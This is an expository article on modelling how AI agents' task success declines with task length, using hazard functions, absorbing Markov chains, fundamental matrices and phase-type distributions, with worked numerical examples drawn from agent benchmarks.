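# Modelling how AI agent success falls with task length: absorbing Markov chains and phase-type distributions

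## Success curves, hazards and Markov chains

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. At each step it issues a command or writes some code, reads the result and chooses its next move, until it submits its work or uses up its budget. Agents complete long tasks less often than short ones. Survival analysis and the theory of Markov chains help describe that decline. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, studies the time until an event, such as a death, a machine breakdown or a mistake from which an agent never recovers. The theory of Markov chains studies systems that move at random among a set of states, some of which they may be unable to leave. Together, they can be used to turn an assumption about how agents fail into a curve to compare with data.

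If an agent completes half of all one-hour tasks, the share of two-hour tasks it completes depends on how its risk of failure changes during a task. If the risk is the same in the second hour as in the first, the agent will complete a quarter of them, because it has to get through both hours. If mistakes accumulate and make the second hour riskier, it will complete less than a quarter. If most of the risk comes early, for example from misreading the request or failing to install the software, an agent that has survived the first hour will probably survive the second too, and the share could be anywhere from a quarter to nearly a half.

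So an agent's success rate at one task length does not determine its success rate at another. This is a problem because people often care about lengths far from those where success is easy to measure. They want to know whether an agent can do a week's work at all, or whether it can do a five-minute job 999 times out of 1,000.

### Task length and the time horizon

The hour in that question is the time a skilled person takes to do the task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, assembled 170 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and related fields for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). The shortest take a person about a second and the longest about 30 hours. METR timed skilled people on most of the tasks, in over 800 attempts, and defined each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times. For 21 tasks,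 it had to estimate the length. It then ran each AI agent about eight times on each task.

Plotting an agent's success rate against task length gives its success curve: the probability that the agent completes a task, as a function of the task's length. Kwa and colleagues smooth the raw points with a logistic curve in the logarithm of length, which comes to

success probability = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

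where t is the task length in human time and the fit chooses h and β separately for each agent. At t = h the formula gives one half, whatever β is. That length is the agent's 50% time horizon, or T50: the task length at which its estimated success probability is one half. The other parameter, β, sets how steeply success drops on either side.

Solving the same formula for t gives the horizon at any success probability p. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives this as h(1/p − 1)^(1/β), so T80, the task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time, is h(1/4)^(1/β). When β = 1, T80 is a quarter of T50. Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between roughly 0.8 and 1.

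A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, though people often think it means the agent can work on its own for two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR times skilled workers who are new to the project, as a new hire or an outside contractor would be. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix issues as the people who maintained it, so the same job can be a one-hour task or a ten-hour task depending on who is timed.

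Task length can also mean the number of steps a task requires. This measure suits logs of agents' actions and artificial tasks that researchers can make as long as they like. Converting a hazard per step into a hazard per human minute requires knowing how many steps correspond to a minute of human work, and that number may change as tasks get longer.

METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems in a row as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task, because anyone could split the problems among many workers. A proper multi-hour task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next problem. This gives some reason to doubt that a two-hour task can be treated as two one-hour tasks done in sequence.

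The other is what "half" means. The agent could have an even chance on every task of the given length, or it could always solve half of them and never solve the rest. METR says the truth lies in between, and gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the remaining third. Tasks of similar length can therefore differ greatly in how hard they are for the agent. Such differences between tasks or agents pooled in one curve are called heterogeneity, and they are the main reason the shape of a success curve is hard to interpret.

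### Survival function and hazard

To get from a success curve to a claim about what happens during a task, imagine that every run has a point T at which it goes wrong beyond repair, with T in the same units as task length. The survival function is the probability that this has not happened by length t:

S(t) = Pr(T > t).

The agent completes a task of length t if T is greater than t, so the success curve is the survival function of T.

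That last step implicitly assumes that a two-hour task is a one-hour task followed by another hour of the same sort of work. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, calls this the prefix assumption and notes that time-horizon data cannot test it, since each task appears in them at only one length. METR's fit uses only whether each run passed or failed, not when it went wrong. Anyone who uses such data to describe an agent as "failing in the 40th minute" is inferring the time of failure from other, shorter tasks.

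The hazard is the chance of failing in the next unit of length, given no failure so far. When length comes in steps, the hazard at step n is

h(n) = 1 − S(n)/S(n−1).

If 100 runs start, and 80 are still sound after step 9 and 76 after step 10, the hazard at step 10 is 1 − 76/80, or 5%. This is higher than the 4% of original runs that failed at that step because the hazard excludes the 20 that had already failed. To get the survival function from the hazards, we multiply the chances of getting past each step: S(n) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(n)).

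*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this stepwise hazard on episodes of at most 20 steps. The event is the agent's first "claim", which ends the episode, and the hazard at step t is the probability of a claim at t given that the agent has made none through step t − 1. If an agent reaches step 20 without a claim, we know only a lower bound on its event time. Statisticians call such a run censored, and survival methods can include it without treating the cut-off as the event time.

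For length measured in continuous time, the hazard becomes a rate:

h(t) = −S′(t)/S(t).

Here −S′(t) is how fast runs are failing at length t, and dividing by S(t) gives the failure rate among runs that have not yet failed. Mann explains in *Key Functions in Survival Analysis* that the hazard times a short interval is approximately the probability of the event in that interval for someone who has survived to its start. The hazard is a rate, so it has units (such as per minute) and, unlike a probability, can exceed 1. Integrating the hazard from 0 to t gives the cumulative hazard H(t), and S(t) = e^(−H(t)).

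In the simplest case the hazard is a constant, λ. Success then declines exponentially with task length, S(t) = e^(−λt), and the agent has a half-life of ln 2/λ, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one human hour has a hazard of about 1.2% per human minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the success probability. The curve is also memoryless, so an agent that gets through the first hour still has a 50% chance of getting through the next. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by Toby Ord, illustrates this with a two-day job. If the agent has a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work, it has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

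Ord proposed a constant hazard as a good description of METR's agents, but after a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026) he withdrew it in favour of a hazard that falls as a task goes on (*Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*). The constant hazard is still a useful baseline, but it is a hypothesis to test rather than an established fact about agents.

How much depends on this shows up in a small calculation. The table gives the success probabilities of three made-up agents, each with a T50 of exactly one human hour. All three follow the formula S(t) = 2^(−t^k), with t in hours. Setting k = 1 makes the hazard constant, k = 2 makes it rise in proportion to length, and k = 1/2 makes it fall as one over the square root of length. (This is a form of the Weibull curve, a standard choice in survival analysis.)

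| Task length (human time) | Constant hazard | Rising hazard | Falling hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.9% | 99.98% | 91.4% |
| 15 minutes | 84.1% | 95.8% | 70.7% |
| 30 minutes | 70.7% | 84.1% | 61.3% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 6.3% | 37.5% |
| 4 hours | 6.3% | under 0.01% | 25% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | practically 0 | 14.1% |

The two-hour row gives three possible answers to the opening question, with success rates of 25%, about 6% and about 38%. Each agent has a 50% chance of failing during its first hour. For an agent that survives that hour, the chance of failing in the second is still 50% if the hazard is constant, 87.5% if it rises as in the table, and 25% if it falls.

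The three curves cross at one hour, the T50 that all three agents share. For a given T50, a falling hazard puts more of the risk at the very start of a task, so the agent with the falling hazard does best on long tasks but worst on short ones. Its 99% horizon is less than a second, compared with 52 seconds for the constant hazard and about 7 minutes for the rising one. Agents with the same T50 can therefore have 99% horizons that differ by a factor of more than 500.

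METR's logistic curve also implies a hazard, though METR does not present it that way. With β = 1, the success probability is h/(h + t) and the hazard is 1/(h + t), which falls from the start. An agent on that curve with a one-hour horizon would complete a third of two-hour tasks. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve while the hazard within each task stays flat or rises, so the curve does not show that an agent's hazard falls as it proceeds through a particular task. Zhao shows that a pooled success curve alone cannot separate these cases.

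### Markov chains

A hazard summarizes how failure varies with task length, but not why. Markov chains provide possible explanations. A Markov chain models a system that is in one state at a time and, at each step, moves to another state or stays put with given probabilities.

The smallest useful chain for modelling agents has two states, "working" and "failed". At each step, a working agent fails with probability p and continues working with probability 1 − p. "Failed" is an absorbing state, meaning the chain never leaves it after entering. "Working" is a transient state, meaning the chain eventually leaves it for good. *A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains* (2022) defines an absorbing Markov chain as one in which every state has some path to an absorbing state, and this chain meets that definition as long as p is greater than zero.

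What makes the chain a Markov chain is the Markov property: the probabilities for the next step depend on the present state and on nothing earlier. A working agent at step 50 has exactly the prospects of a working agent at step 2. Its chance of still working after n steps is therefore

S(n) = (1 − p)^n,

and putting this into the formula for h(n) returns p at every step. With p = 1%, about half of the runs have failed by step 69. The two-state chain is the constant-hazard model written as a story about states, and no value of p will make it produce either of the other two columns of the table.

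Whether a model of an agent's run has the Markov property depends on the states the modeller chooses. Agents built on language models reread their own earlier output, so an early mistake can affect the rest of the run. If it does, a single "working" state is too coarse, and the modeller can split it into "working, no mistakes so far" and "working, with an unnoticed mistake in the code", which makes the relevant history part of the present state. How well this works in a given case is an empirical question. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Tran-Truong and Le, 2026) fits chains with separate absorbing states for success and failure to logs of agent runs, and checks whether knowing the previous state as well as the current one improves the description enough to justify the extra parameters. If it does, the chain's states leave out some relevant history.

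Splitting the working state also lets a Markov chain's hazard change over time. Suppose runs with an unnoticed mistake fail more often than runs without one. All runs start without mistakes, and some pick them up along the way. Among the runs that have not yet failed, the share with a mistake grows for a while, so the overall hazard rises even though every transition probability stays fixed. Other arrangements of states make the hazard fall.

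Engineers have used such models of failure for decades. In *A User-Oriented Software Reliability Model*, Cheung (1980) computed a program's reliability from the reliability of its modules and the measured probabilities of passing from one module to another. The time that a chain with finitely many transient states takes to reach absorption has a phase-type distribution. Marcel Neuts defined this class of distributions in general form in 1975. According to Commault and Mocanu's *Phase-type distributions and representations* (2003), Erlang (1917) and Jensen (1949) had already worked with several stages in sequence or other special structures.

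## Setting up the chain and computing success from it

To get a success curve from a Markov chain, a modeller must choose the unit in which the chain advances, the states it moves among, and what counts as success. All three choices affect the curve. The chain worked through below gives a 59% chance of success at 100 steps if success means avoiding failure, 53% if the work must also be free of errors at the end, and 5% if the agent must never make an error.

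### The clock

A chain can advance by minutes of skilled-human time, by steps that the task requires, or by steps that the agent actually takes.

Measuring task length in human minutes suits benchmark results like METR's, but a chain fitted to those results assumes that a long task is a short one with more of the same work added (the prefix assumption).

Required steps are easiest to count in artificial tasks. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) uses the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which n disks need at least 2^n − 1 moves, so 20 disks need just over a million. The researchers tested language models on a random sample of the moves. As the number of disks grew, the error rate per move stayed about the same. This is evidence for a constant error rate on moves attempted in isolation, but weaker evidence about a single agent working through the whole puzzle with its own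 earlier mistakes in view.

For ordinary work, someone has to estimate the number of required steps. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, did this for 396 tasks. They gave each task a bracket of human time, from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours, and separately estimated how many tool calls a correct solution would take, because a pilot study showed that the two can diverge a lot between kinds of work. Their results suggest that human time isn't a uniform measure of task length either. Between the shortest and longest brackets, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 on software tasks but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document-processing tasks, so no single hazard per human minute could describe both.

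The number of steps taken is the easiest measure of task length to record, but it partly depends on how the run goes. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, point out that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. *Search More, Think Less* (2026) raised an agent's step limit from 50 to 300 on BrowseComp, a benchmark of web-search questions. The median length of successful runs showed no clear rise, while the median length of failed runs rose in line with the limit, because most failed runs continued until the limit stopped them. Plotting success against steps taken in these data would make long runs look much riskier than short ones, when the runs were long because the agent was failing. A survival model that treated the cut-off as the moment of failure would also put most failures at the limit, regardless of where the agent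 went wrong.

Steps taken are still the right measure of time for predicting whether an agent will finish within a given number of steps. A success curve should instead use a task length that we can fix before the run starts.

### The states

The states need to capture everything about the agent's current situation that affects its risk of failing later. One option is to define them from logs. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* groups logged steps by features such as the type of tool and whether the step is a retry, which produces states like "plan", "tool call" and "retry". These states are easy to recognise in a log, but an agent editing the right file and one editing the wrong file are both in the state "editing a file", even though their chances of success differ.

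The other option is to define states by the condition of the work. *Failure as a Process* (2026), a study of coding agents that work from the command line, uses "error" for a problem at a particular step and "failure" for the final outcome of a run. Agents recover from some errors and never correct others. This suggests three states:

- clean: the work contains no uncorrected error;
- contaminated: the work contains an error that the agent could still correct;
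- failed: the run is beyond repair.

Some evidence supports including the contaminated state. Wang and colleagues cite results from SWE-agent, an early coding agent. With GPT-4, its file edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Some of that gap may exist because harder tasks cause both the first failure and the later ones.

Analysts have to judge where to draw the line between contaminated and failed, and their choice affects the estimated chances of both failure and recovery. *Failure as a Process* counts an error as unrecoverable if the researchers didn't see the agent recover from it, but warns that this doesn't prove recovery was impossible. With a longer budget, the agent might have corrected some of those errors.

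Wang and colleagues write down a chain with these three states. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q. A contaminated run recovers with probability r, fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A clean run can't fail without becoming contaminated first. They choose q = 0.03 and b = 0.05 as illustrative values, not measurements of any agent. Adding r = 0.20, chosen here for the same purpose, gives these probabilities:

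| From | To clean | To contaminated | To failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Contaminated | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| Failed | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The matrix Q is the part of this table for moves between transient states, so its rows are (0.97, 0.03) and (0.20, 0.75). The contaminated row sums to 0.95, and the remaining 0.05 is the chance of failure.

We also need a row vector α that gives the probability of starting in each transient state. Here it is (1, 0) because every run starts clean. Multiplying α by Q moves the chain forward one step and gives (0.97, 0.03). Multiplying by Q again gives (0.9469, 0.0516), whose entries add up to 0.9985. The remaining 0.0015 is the chance that the run picked up an error at the first step and failed at the second. In general, the two entries of αQ^n are the chances that the run is clean and contaminated, respectively, after n steps.

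### What counts as success

The most lenient definition of success is that the run hasn't failed within L steps. To get its probability, we add up the chances of being in any transient state:

S(L) = αQ^L·1,

where 1 is a column of ones. After 100 steps, the example chain has a 52.5% chance of being clean and a 6.4% chance of being contaminated, so its survival probability is 0.590.

The clean-end probability leaves out the contaminated runs:

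C(L) = αQ^L·e_clean,

where e_clean is a column with a one for the clean state and a zero elsewhere. At 100 steps this is 0.525. Which of the two better predicts a benchmark score depends on the grading. If the benchmark's tests catch every uncorrected error, the score should match the clean-end probability. If they miss some, it will lie somewhere between the two.

Both definitions allow the agent to make errors along the way. The chance of taking 100 steps without an error is 0.97^100, or 4.8%, and recovery accounts for the difference between that and 52.5%. When r = 0, the agent never corrects its first error, so the clean-end probability drops to 4.8%.

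| Steps | Survival, r = 0 | Clean end, r = 0 | Survival, r = 0.20 | Clean end, r = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.5% | 73.7% | 96.5% | 86.4% |
| 50 | 43.0% | 21.8% | 77.6% | 69.1% |
| 100 | 11.0% | 4.8% | 59.0% | 52.5% |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.2% | 34.1% | 30.4% |

The definition of success matters much more for an agent that can't recover. Without recovery, T50 is about 44 steps if success means survival and 23 if it means a clean end. With r = 0.20, the figures are about 130 and 109. A benchmark that switched from the first definition to the second could therefore halve one agent's measured horizon and cut another's by only a sixth.

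These formulas count steps in the contaminated state towards L, just like steps in the clean state. That is reasonable if an agent with an unnoticed bug carries on building the rest of the program. If the agent stops making progress while it looks for the bug, L measures steps taken rather than progress through the task, and the model needs another way to represent finishing the task.

Some tasks come in stages, each of which the agent has to pass before it starts the next. The success probability is then

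αM^L·1,

where L is now the number of stages. The entry of M in row i and column j is the chance that an agent starting a stage in state i passes it and starts the next in state j. Reliability engineers have similar models. *Reliability analysis of general phased mission systems with a new survival signature* (2018) treats a mission as a series of phases that the system must complete in turn, and the structure of the system can change from one phase to the next. In *Towards Refinement and Generalization of Reliability Models Based on Component States* (2019), the calculation takes a starting vector, multiplies it by one matrix for each component of a system, and ends with a column vector. For a task whose stages differ, the same approach gives αM₁M₂…M_L·1.

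We need a matrix because an agent can pass a stage and still end it contaminated. Suppose we divide the 100 steps of the example into ten stages of ten steps, and an agent passes a stage if it doesn't fail during it. M is then Q^10, with rows (0.864, 0.101) and (0.674, 0.123). The row sums are the probabilities of passing a stage, which are 96.5% for an agent that starts it clean and 79.7% for one that starts it contaminated. If we measured only the first stage and raised 96.5% to the tenth power, we would predict that 70% of agents pass all ten. The matrix gives the correct answer, 59%, because it accounts for agents that start later stages contaminated.

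Success also depends on what happens between stages. If a reviewer corrects any contaminated work before the next stage starts, the 70% figure is correct. If the reviewer instead ends the run on finding contaminated work, success falls to 0.864^10, or 23%. Such checks end many runs that would have recovered on their own, so a task that requires sound work at every milestone is much harder than one of the same length that requires it only at the end.

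The probabilities can also change at known points within a task. *An approach to non-homogenous phase-type distributions through multiple cut-points* (2025) models this by switching to a new matrix at each point. If an agent spends 30 steps reading a codebase and the rest of the task editing it, its probability of surviving L steps, for L above 30, is αQ₁^30·Q₂^(L−30)·1, where Q₁ is the matrix for reading and Q₂ is the matrix for editing.

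### The fundamental matrix

Another way to describe a chain is by how often it visits each state before absorption. Suppose a run starts in state i. Its expected number of visits to state j is the chance of being there at the start, plus the chance of being there after one step, plus the chance after two steps, and so on. These chances are entries of the powers of Q, so the matrix of expected visits is

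N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + …,

where I is the identity matrix. This is a geometric series. If we stop it at Q^m and multiply by I − Q, everything cancels except I − Q^(m+1). The run eventually leaves the transient states for good, so Q^(m+1) shrinks to zero as m grows, leaving N(I − Q) = I. Therefore

N = (I − Q)⁻¹.

This is called the fundamental matrix. For the example, I − Q has rows (0.03, −0.03) and (−0.20, 0.25), and its determinant is 0.0015, which is q times b. Inverting it gives the expected number of steps in each state before failure, including the starting step:

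| Starting state | Steps clean | Steps contaminated | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 166.7 | 20 | 186.7 |
| Contaminated | 133.3 | 20 | 153.3 |

The average number of contaminated steps, 20, doesn't depend on the recovery rate. Every run in this chain eventually fails, and it can fail only from the contaminated state, where each step carries a 5% risk. Recovery adds clean steps between spells of contamination. With r = 0.20 and b = 0.05, the agent corrects four errors out of five, so the average run goes through five spells of contamination before it fails. Each spell follows an average of 33.3 clean steps, which gives 166.7 clean steps in total. Without recovery, the average run would have 33.3 clean steps and 20 contaminated ones, or 53.3 in total.

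The totals are the entries of t = N·1, the vector of mean times to absorption. For a run that starts clean, this works out as

mean steps to failure = (q + r + b)/(qb) = 186.7.

N also gives the variance, which is (2N − I)t minus t with each entry squared. For a clean start, this is about 33,300 steps squared, so the standard deviation is 183 steps, almost as large as the mean. About 22% of runs fail within 50 steps, while nearly 7% last beyond 500. These long runs raise the mean above the T50 of 130 steps, so mean time to failure isn't a substitute for a time horizon.

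The example has only one absorbing state, so failure is certain if the run goes on forever. To model an agent that can finish its task, we add a second absorbing state for success. Let R be the matrix of one-step probabilities from each transient state to each absorbing state. A run ends in success by visiting some transient state and then moving from there to success. The chance of this is the expected number of visits to each transient state times the chance of success from it, summed over the states. The matrix of these probabilities is

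B = NR.

Suppose a clean agent finishes with probability 0.01 at each step, so a task takes an average of 100 clean steps. The rows of Q become (0.96, 0.03) and (0.20, 0.75), and the rows of N become (62.5, 7.5) and (50, 10). An agent that starts clean spends an average of 62.5 steps in the clean state, the only state from which it can finish, so it succeeds with probability 62.5 × 0.01, or 62.5%. It fails with probability 7.5 × 0.05, or 37.5%. If it starts contaminated, its chance of success is 50%.

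The choice of absorbing states can fix the probability of success in advance. *The 4/δ Bound* (2025) applies these formulas to a language model that revises its output until a formal verifier accepts it. The only absorbing state in that chain is "Verified", so success is certain and the formulas describe only how long it takes. The mean is (4 − 3δ)/δ steps, where δ is a probability that governs progress, so δ = 0.5 gives five steps. A developer who needs to know how often the loop gets stuck would have to add a state for that.

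### Finishing within a step budget

Real agents have a limited number of steps. To finish at exactly step n, a run must spend n − 1 steps moving among transient states and then move to success, which has probability αQ^(n−1)·R_success, where R_success is the success column of R. If we add this up over the first d steps, the powers of Q form a geometric series again, and the chance of finishing within a budget of d steps is

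α(I − Q^d)N·R_success.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses this formula for agents. As d grows, Q^d approaches zero and the formula approaches αN·R_success, the chance of eventual success. The table gives the formula's results for the chain above and for a chain for tasks twice as long, in which a clean agent finishes with probability 0.005 per step.

| Step budget | 100 clean steps needed on average | 200 clean steps needed on average |
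|---|---|---|
| 25 | 19.4% | 10.2% |
| 50 | 32.6% | 18.1% |
| 100 | 48.1% | 28.9% |
| 200 | 59.2% | 39.4% |
| No limit | 62.5% | 45.5% |

Success rises with the budget and falls with task length. Curves of these two relationships are easy to confuse because both plot success against a number of steps, and the same name has been used for both. Khanal and colleagues introduced the term "reliability decay curve" for a plot of success against human task duration, where success means that several attempts at the same task all succeed. This curve normally falls. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses the same name for the chance of finishing within d steps, which can never fall as d increases. The slope of this second curve shows how quickly agents finish and is not a failure rate.

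Measured success rates rise with the step budget, but they level off at very different points. *DeskCraft* (2026) tested Kimi K2.6, a language model, on professional desktop software with a limit of 300 steps. The model had completed 17.0% of tasks by step 25, 34.3% by step 100 and 35.7% by step 181, and it completed no more after step 200. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks, raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls helped consistently, but raising it from 10 to 15 made little difference. *Odysseys* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 perfectly completed 44.5% of hard web tasks within 100 steps and 76.5% within 200, and its success rate was still rising. Another 14.5% of its runs hit the 200-step limit. If all of those had eventually succeeded, the total would have reached 91%, but at least one looked unlikely to, because the agent had spent 140 steps comparing hotel rates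 and never produced the trip plan it was asked for.

A tight step limit can also distort the success curve. In the table, doubling the task length lowers success by 27% with no limit (from 62.5% to 45.5%), by 40% with a limit of 100 steps, and by 47% with a limit of 25. The chances of error, recovery and failure at each step are the same throughout. An analyst who ignored the limit would overestimate the failure rate on long tasks and might conclude that the hazard rises with length, so it's worth checking how many runs hit the limit at each task length before fitting a chain to pass rates.

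### Phase-type formulas

When failure is the only absorbing state, the time to absorption T has a discrete phase-type distribution. Let f = (I − Q)·1 be the column of one-step failure probabilities, which is (0, 0.05) in the first example. *Markov embedding of ranked unlabelled evolutionary trees and its applications* (2026) derives the probability of absorption at exactly step m by the same reasoning as above. The chain has to make m − 1 moves among transient states and then exit, so

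Pr(T = m) = αQ^(m−1)·f.

The chance that failure has happened by step m is 1 − αQ^m·1. Dividing the chance of failing at step m by the chance of surviving to step m − 1 gives the hazard:

h(m) = αQ^(m−1)·f / (αQ^(m−1)·1).

In the example, the hazard is 5% times the share of surviving runs that are contaminated. It is zero at the first step, 0.15% at the second and about 0.5% by the tenth, and later settles at a level that depends on the largest eigenvalue of Q.

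For length in continuous time, such as human minutes, rates replace the one-step probabilities. Let A be the matrix of rates among transient states. Each entry off the diagonal is the rate of moving from one state to another, and each diagonal entry is minus the total rate of leaving that state. Bladt, Peralta and Yslas (2025), in *Assessing continuous common-shock risk through matrix distributions*, give the standard formulas, which in the present notation are

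S(t) = αe^(At)·1 and density = αe^(At)·a,

where a = −A·1 is the column of failure rates. The matrix exponential e^(At) is the sum I + At + (At)²/2! + (At)³/3! + …, and it plays the part that Q^n plays in discrete time.

The continuous-time counterpart of N is (−A)⁻¹, whose entries are the expected times in each state before absorption. *Phase-type distributions in population genetics* (2018) calls it the Green matrix. If we turn the example's probabilities into rates of 0.03, 0.20 and 0.05 per human minute, A equals Q − I, so the Green matrix equals N and the mean time to failure is again 186.7, now in minutes. The probability of surviving 100 minutes is 0.591, compared with 0.590 for 100 steps. The choice between discrete and continuous time makes little difference when the chances per step are this small, but it matters more when an agent can fail within its first few steps.

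With enough phases, phase-type distributions can approximate any distribution of positive times as closely as we like, as Bladt and colleagues explain. That makes them useful for describing success curves, but it also means that a good fit is weak evidence that the states are real. *Phase-type distributions in population genetics* warns that these models can have far more parameters than they need. A three-state chain is more informative when someone has also measured how often agents make and correct errors.

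### What a small improvement is worth

A developer might want to know whether it would help more to prevent errors or to correct them. The fundamental matrix gives an approximate answer without rerunning the benchmark. Suppose a change to the agent turns Q into Q + εΔ, where Δ says which probabilities change and in what proportion, and ε is a small number. Differentiating N(I − Q) = I shows that N changes by approximately εNΔN. The chance of eventual success therefore changes by approximately

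ε·αNΔN·R_success.

*Information Geometry of Absorbing Markov-Chain and Discriminative Random Walks* (2026) derives NΔN as a sum over paths, which makes it easier to interpret. Each term represents some number of ordinary steps, then one changed step, then some further number of ordinary steps. The left N counts how often a run reaches the changed step, and N·R_success on the right gives the chance of success afterwards.

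In the chain where a clean agent finishes with probability 0.01 per step, the chance of eventual success is 62.5% from the clean state and 50% from the contaminated state, a difference of 12.5 percentage points. Lowering q by ε shifts that much probability from the contaminated state to the clean state at each clean step. An average run has 62.5 clean steps, so success rises by about 62.5 × 0.125 × ε, or 7.8ε. Raising r by ε makes the same shift at each contaminated step, but an average run has only 7.5 of those, so success rises by about 0.94ε.

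With ε = 0.005, the formula predicts a gain of 3.9 percentage points from lowering q to 0.025 and 0.5 points from raising r to 0.205. Recomputing NR exactly gives 4.2 and 0.5 points. Preventing errors by lowering q is about eight times as effective as raising r by the same amount, because the agent takes about eight times as many clean steps as contaminated ones.

But equal changes in probability may not be equally hard to achieve. Cutting q by 0.005 removes a sixth of all errors, while raising r by 0.005 improves the recovery rate by only a fortieth. A 10% improvement in either one has nearly the same effect. Lowering q to 0.027 raises success to 64.9%, and raising r to 0.22 raises it to 64.3%.

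Recovery can look more important when the changes are large. Wang and colleagues note that raising r from 0 to 0.25 in their chain increases survival at 100 steps from about 0.1 to about 0.6, and they conclude that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery. The reason is that r can rise from 0 to as much as 0.95, while q can fall by only 0.03. In the chain without a success state, raising r from 0 to 0.20 increases the mean time to failure from 53.3 steps to 186.7. At r = 0.20 the agent corrects four errors out of five, and to get the same mean without any recovery, the developer would have to cut q to a fifth of its value, from 0.03 to 0.006.

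The sensitivity formula in *Measuring the Unmeasurable* requires that the probabilities of moving straight to success stay the same and that any probability taken from moves between transient states go to failure. It also requires ε to be below a limit, which is about 0.007 in this example. Even below that limit, the formula's error bound is of little use here. For ε = 0.005, the bound is more than 100 percentage points, while the actual error is at most 0.3 points. For a chain this small, it's easier to recompute NR with the new probabilities.

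In practice, a change to an agent would probably affect several probabilities at once. For example, a reviewer that interrupts the agent whenever something looks wrong might raise r, but its false alarms could lead the agent to break work that was fine, which would raise q. Both changes can go into the same Δ, and to first order their effects add. Because there are about eight clean steps for every contaminated one, the increase in r would have to be more than eight times the increase in q for the reviewer to help.

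## State structures that give exponential or faster decline

How a chain's states connect determines whether success declines exponentially with task length, faster than that or more slowly. A chain with one transient state gives an exponential decline, but larger chains can too, including those in which the agent regularly makes and corrects errors. Success declines faster than exponentially in chains where a run has to pass through several states before it can fail.

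### One transient state

With a single transient state, Q is just the number 1 − h, where h is the chance of failing at each step, and αQ^n·1 reduces to the constant-hazard curve

S(n) = (1 − h)^n.

This is the only memoryless curve. On such a curve S(m + n)/S(m), the chance of surviving n more steps after the first m, always equals S(n), so

S(m + n) = S(m)S(n).

Setting m = 1 gives S(2) = S(1)², then S(3) = S(1)S(2) = S(1)³, and so on up to S(n) = S(1)^n. Writing h for 1 − S(1) gives the formula above. In continuous time, the same equation determines S at every rational length and, because a survival function never increases, at every other length too. This gives S(t) = e^(−λt) with λ = −ln S(1).

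The rate λ is slightly larger than the chance of failing at each step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that N independent steps with error probability ε all succeed with probability (1 − ε)^N, which is at most e^(−εN). For 50 steps with an error probability of 5%, the success probability is 7.7% and the bound is 8.2%.

On an exponential curve, one horizon determines all the others. T80 is about 0.32 times T50 (ln 0.8/ln 0.5), and T99 is about 1/69 of T50. Ord compared the first ratio with METR's results for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a T50 of 59 minutes and a T80 of 15 minutes. The measured ratio was 0.25, which he considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise in the data.

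The exponential success curve is the only memoryless one, but it doesn't imply that an agent has only one state. Suppose an agent moves between planning, editing and testing, and has a 1% chance of failing at each step in all three states. Every row of Q then sums to 0.99, so multiplying Q by a column of ones gives 0.99 times that column. S(n) is therefore 0.99^n, however the agent moves between the three states.

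### Stages that start afresh

Errors and repairs can also leave the curve exponential. Take a task made of stages, and suppose that at each attempt the agent completes the stage with probability 0.95 or makes an error with probability 0.05. It repairs an error with probability 0.8 and then tries the stage again. With probability 0.2 the error is fatal. If s is the chance of eventually completing the stage, then

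s = 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × s,

because a repaired error puts the agent back where it started. Solving for s gives 0.95/0.96, or 0.9896.

If the agent starts every stage afresh, with nothing left over from earlier errors, its chance of completing L stages is s^L. For 50 stages this is 0.592, and the half-life is about 66 stages. In general, an agent that errs with probability e and repairs with probability r completes a stage with probability (1 − e)/(1 − er). With e = 0.05, the results are:

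| Repair probability | Stage success | Success over 50 stages | Half-life in stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95.0% | 7.7% | 13.5 |
| 0.5 | 97.4% | 27.3% | 26.7 |
| 0.8 | 98.96% | 59.2% | 66.2 |
| 0.9 | 99.5% | 76.9% | 132 |

Repairing four out of five errors makes the half-life nearly five times as long. But the curve in every row is exponential, with T80 at about a third of T50.

In this model, an exponential fit is no evidence either way about how well agents recover from earlier mistakes, although Ord suggested that the constant hazard it implies is indirect evidence that they aren't very good at it. An agent with a half-life of 66 stages could make errors in 5% of attempts and repair most of them, or make errors in 1.04% of stages and never repair any. Both agents would have the same success curve, so telling them apart requires counting errors and repairs in the logs.

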